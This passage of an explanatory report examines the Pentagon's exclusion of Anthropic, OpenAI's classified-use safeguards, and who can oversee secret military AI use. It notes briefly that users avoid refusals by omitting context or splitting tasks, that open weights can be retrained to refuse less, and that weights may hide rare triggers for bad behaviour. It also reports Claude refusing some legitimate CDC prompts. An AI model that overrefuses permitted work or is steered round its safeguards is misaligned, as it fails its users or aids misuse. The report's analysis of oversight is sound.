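| Is a bad motive necessary? | The court required some reason to suspect covert sabotage | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
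| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

In Washington, the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

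This reasoning could apply to any AI developer, because they all shape their models through training. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. The California court reasoned that if the danger was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, signing the contract could not have removed that danger.

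On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

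For now the exclusion stands. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days that the Pentagon had allowed in March had just passed, which suggests that a model is hard to replace when other software depends on it. Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

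Other parts of the government have been less wary. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted in California, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026.

### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

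OpenAI argued that it could accept the phrase because it had safeguards beyond the contract. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, where they might control a weapon directly. OpenAI would run its own safety systems, including classifiers that it could update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI said that together these arrangements would let it verify for itself that the military was respecting the limits.

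After criticism, OpenAI added a clause barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement.

Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked in March. He wasn't a neutral critic, because Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI, but the arrangement does have weaknesses. A classifier may receive a list of phone locations with nothing to show whose they are or how the military got them, or a request to rank possible targets with nothing to show whether an officer will review the ranking. Keeping the model in the cloud doesn't guarantee that review either, because a weapon can act on an answer that arrives over a network.

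The wording also has gaps. The weapons clause applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. The surveillance clause covers intentional surveillance, so it may not cover Americans whose data the military collects while looking for someone else.

Outsiders can't check how well any of this works. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, and people with clearances can't publicly describe a violation that involves classified work. A cleared OpenAI researcher who saw a violation could report it inside the government or urge the company to end the contract. Anthropic couldn't have taken either step in response to prompts it never saw.

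OpenAI therefore has looser terms than Anthropic had but more access, by its own account. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a company might interfere with a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The Pentagon accepted it anyway, which suggests that the contract's wording, or the Pentagon's relations with Anthropic, mattered more than technical control.

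### The case for the state

An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for what its armed forces do, while Amodei answers to Anthropic's board. Even if Amodei's judgement were better than Hegseth's, citizens could not vote Amodei out, and a future head of the company might have much worse judgement. A democracy that lets its suppliers decide which lawful operations to support gives unelected people some control over its foreign policy.

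Soldiers also need to know that their equipment will work. A company's terms can change after a staff revolt or a takeover, or because the company changes its mind, and a commander can't plan around that. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier that takes the work and then reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military relies on.

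The need for secrecy strengthens the argument, because a company that can recognise a forbidden use must know something about the operation, and anyone who knows could leak it or become a target for spies. Even a refusal could reveal something, for example if engineers learned that their filter had blocked an unusual request the night before a raid.

Foreign governments have even more reason to worry, because an American provider also has to obey the US government. When Anthropic disabled Fable in June to comply with a US order, a foreign defence ministry that relied on it would have lost access to it for more than two weeks, whatever the terms of its contract.

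### The case for the company

Developers know more than their customers about how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. Aircraft manufacturers learn from crashes because investigators tell them what happened, but if a model misidentifies a target and its developer never hears of it, the developer may sell the next customer a model with the same fault.

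Requiring only that AI be used lawfully is a weak limit, because the technology develops faster than legislation. Watching everyone used to be impractical because it would take too many analysts. A model that can read millions of messages removes that obstacle without any change in the law. A company that builds such a model bears some responsibility for where it is deployed, and can't meet that responsibility by agreeing never to ask how it is used.

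Secret use also hides abuse from the people who normally expose it. Journalists uncovered the Azure archive through leaked documents and willing sources, but nobody can count on a leak. People harmed by a classified system may never learn that an AI model was involved.

A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model has to decide in advance which uses to allow. It can refuse the sale, or write broad bans that also rule out some justified uses. A supplier with some reliable information about use could accept looser terms, which is roughly the deal OpenAI says it made.

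The two sides' positions are less opposed than the lawsuits make them seem. The government mainly objects to a company having a veto, and the company mainly needs some assurance about how its model is used. Somebody other than the company could provide that assurance, as long as they can see the evidence and the military can't just dismiss them.

### What remains when the provider cannot look

A model can still refuse requests on an air-gapped machine, because it was trained to. But its refusals depend on what is in the conversation, and a user can avoid one by leaving out context or splitting up the task. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude would not answer some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Agencies with sensitive missions therefore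 ask for models that refuse less, which leaves less protection against misuse.

Contract terms may deter officials who respect them, and they give a company grounds to leave if it learns of a breach, but they can't help it discover one. Reviewers with security clearances can help it discover breaches, but if the company pays them, they have a reason not to upset a large customer.

The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand classified records, seems better placed. The defence secretary can still stop an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must then receive an explanation. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

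An inspector could use risk scores like those Claude Gov recorded to choose which conversations to read. Suppose a department has 100,000 AI conversations a month, of which 50 break the rules. An inspector who read 500 at random would have a 22% chance of finding at least one violation. If the scores placed half the violations among the 1,000 most suspicious conversations, reading 100 of those at random would raise the chance to 93%. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone at the Pentagon reviewed Claude's scores for this purpose. The department could adopt such a system without telling the provider anything about its operations.

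Legislatures control budgets and can hold secret hearings, but they depend on what departments tell them. The 2010 law that Hegseth used to designate Anthropic required the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss this. If the Pentagon tells Congress so little about a widely reported dispute, legislators may learn even less about a classified surveillance programme.

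Anthropic could use the courts effectively in California because it knew it had been harmed and could afford to sue. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to an American surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Judges also hesitate to interfere with a war. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the ban, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict.

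The American programme that collected telephone records in bulk is a discouraging precedent. A secret court had approved it and congressional committees had received briefings years before the public learned of it from documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. Two years after the leak, an appeals court held that the programme had gone beyond the law. Access alone was not enough for the official overseers, because they had accepted an interpretation of the law that nobody outside could challenge.

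Public bodies are probably a reasonable substitute for provider monitoring when the misuse is an individual's, such as an analyst who looks up a former partner, because the department also wants to catch that person. They are a weaker substitute when the department's leaders have approved the misuse, which was the case Anthropic had in mind. Oversight would work better in that case with an inspector whom the leaders can't dismiss, who has automatic access to the logs and must report to legislators from more than one party. A provider could make such an inspector a condition of sale without asking to see the logs itself.

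### Firms that run open-weight models themselves

A bank planning a takeover can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. No provider then processes its questions, keeps usage records or raises false alarms about its security team. A court could get the logs only from the bank, and no supplier could suddenly withdraw or change the model. For a few extremely sensitive projects, this gives a firm more confidentiality than any of the monitored services.

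The firm gives up some capability, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the leading American ones. The gap matters little for summarising contracts or searching internal files, but much more for finding weaknesses in software or running a long task without supervision, where the newest models have improved quickly.

Isolating a model can slow users down more than switching to a weaker model would. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the software around the model, because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. A bank that installs a model without such tools could see its staff slowed in the same way. It would also have to buy and maintain expensive chips, some of which would sit idle at night.

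The firm becomes responsible for its own security. If a criminal steals an employee's password, no provider will notice the unusual requests, whereas Anthropic noticed such requests when attackers took over customers' accounts. A large bank can search its own logs, much as it would under the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer, but it has to choose and run the monitoring software itself.

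The firm must also trust weights that it can't fully inspect. Running a Chinese model offline prevents it from sending the bank's secrets anywhere, but wouldn't remove a hidden tendency to write insecure code. Michael's worry about a black box from a hostile supplier applies here too. The firm can test the model before using it, and the model won't change afterwards, but no amount of testing will rule out a rare input that triggers bad behavior.

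When a provider can't monitor a model, the public loses more than the firm does. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less, and no provider will see how they use it. This may matter little for governments and banks, which already have auditors and regulators, but a criminal group with the same model has neither.

Many firms will probably use a hosted model for ordinary work and their own model for secrets. That works best if they divide the work the same way all year. If a bank's merger team stops using the hosted service every time it starts on a deal, the provider's usage records will show when each deal began.
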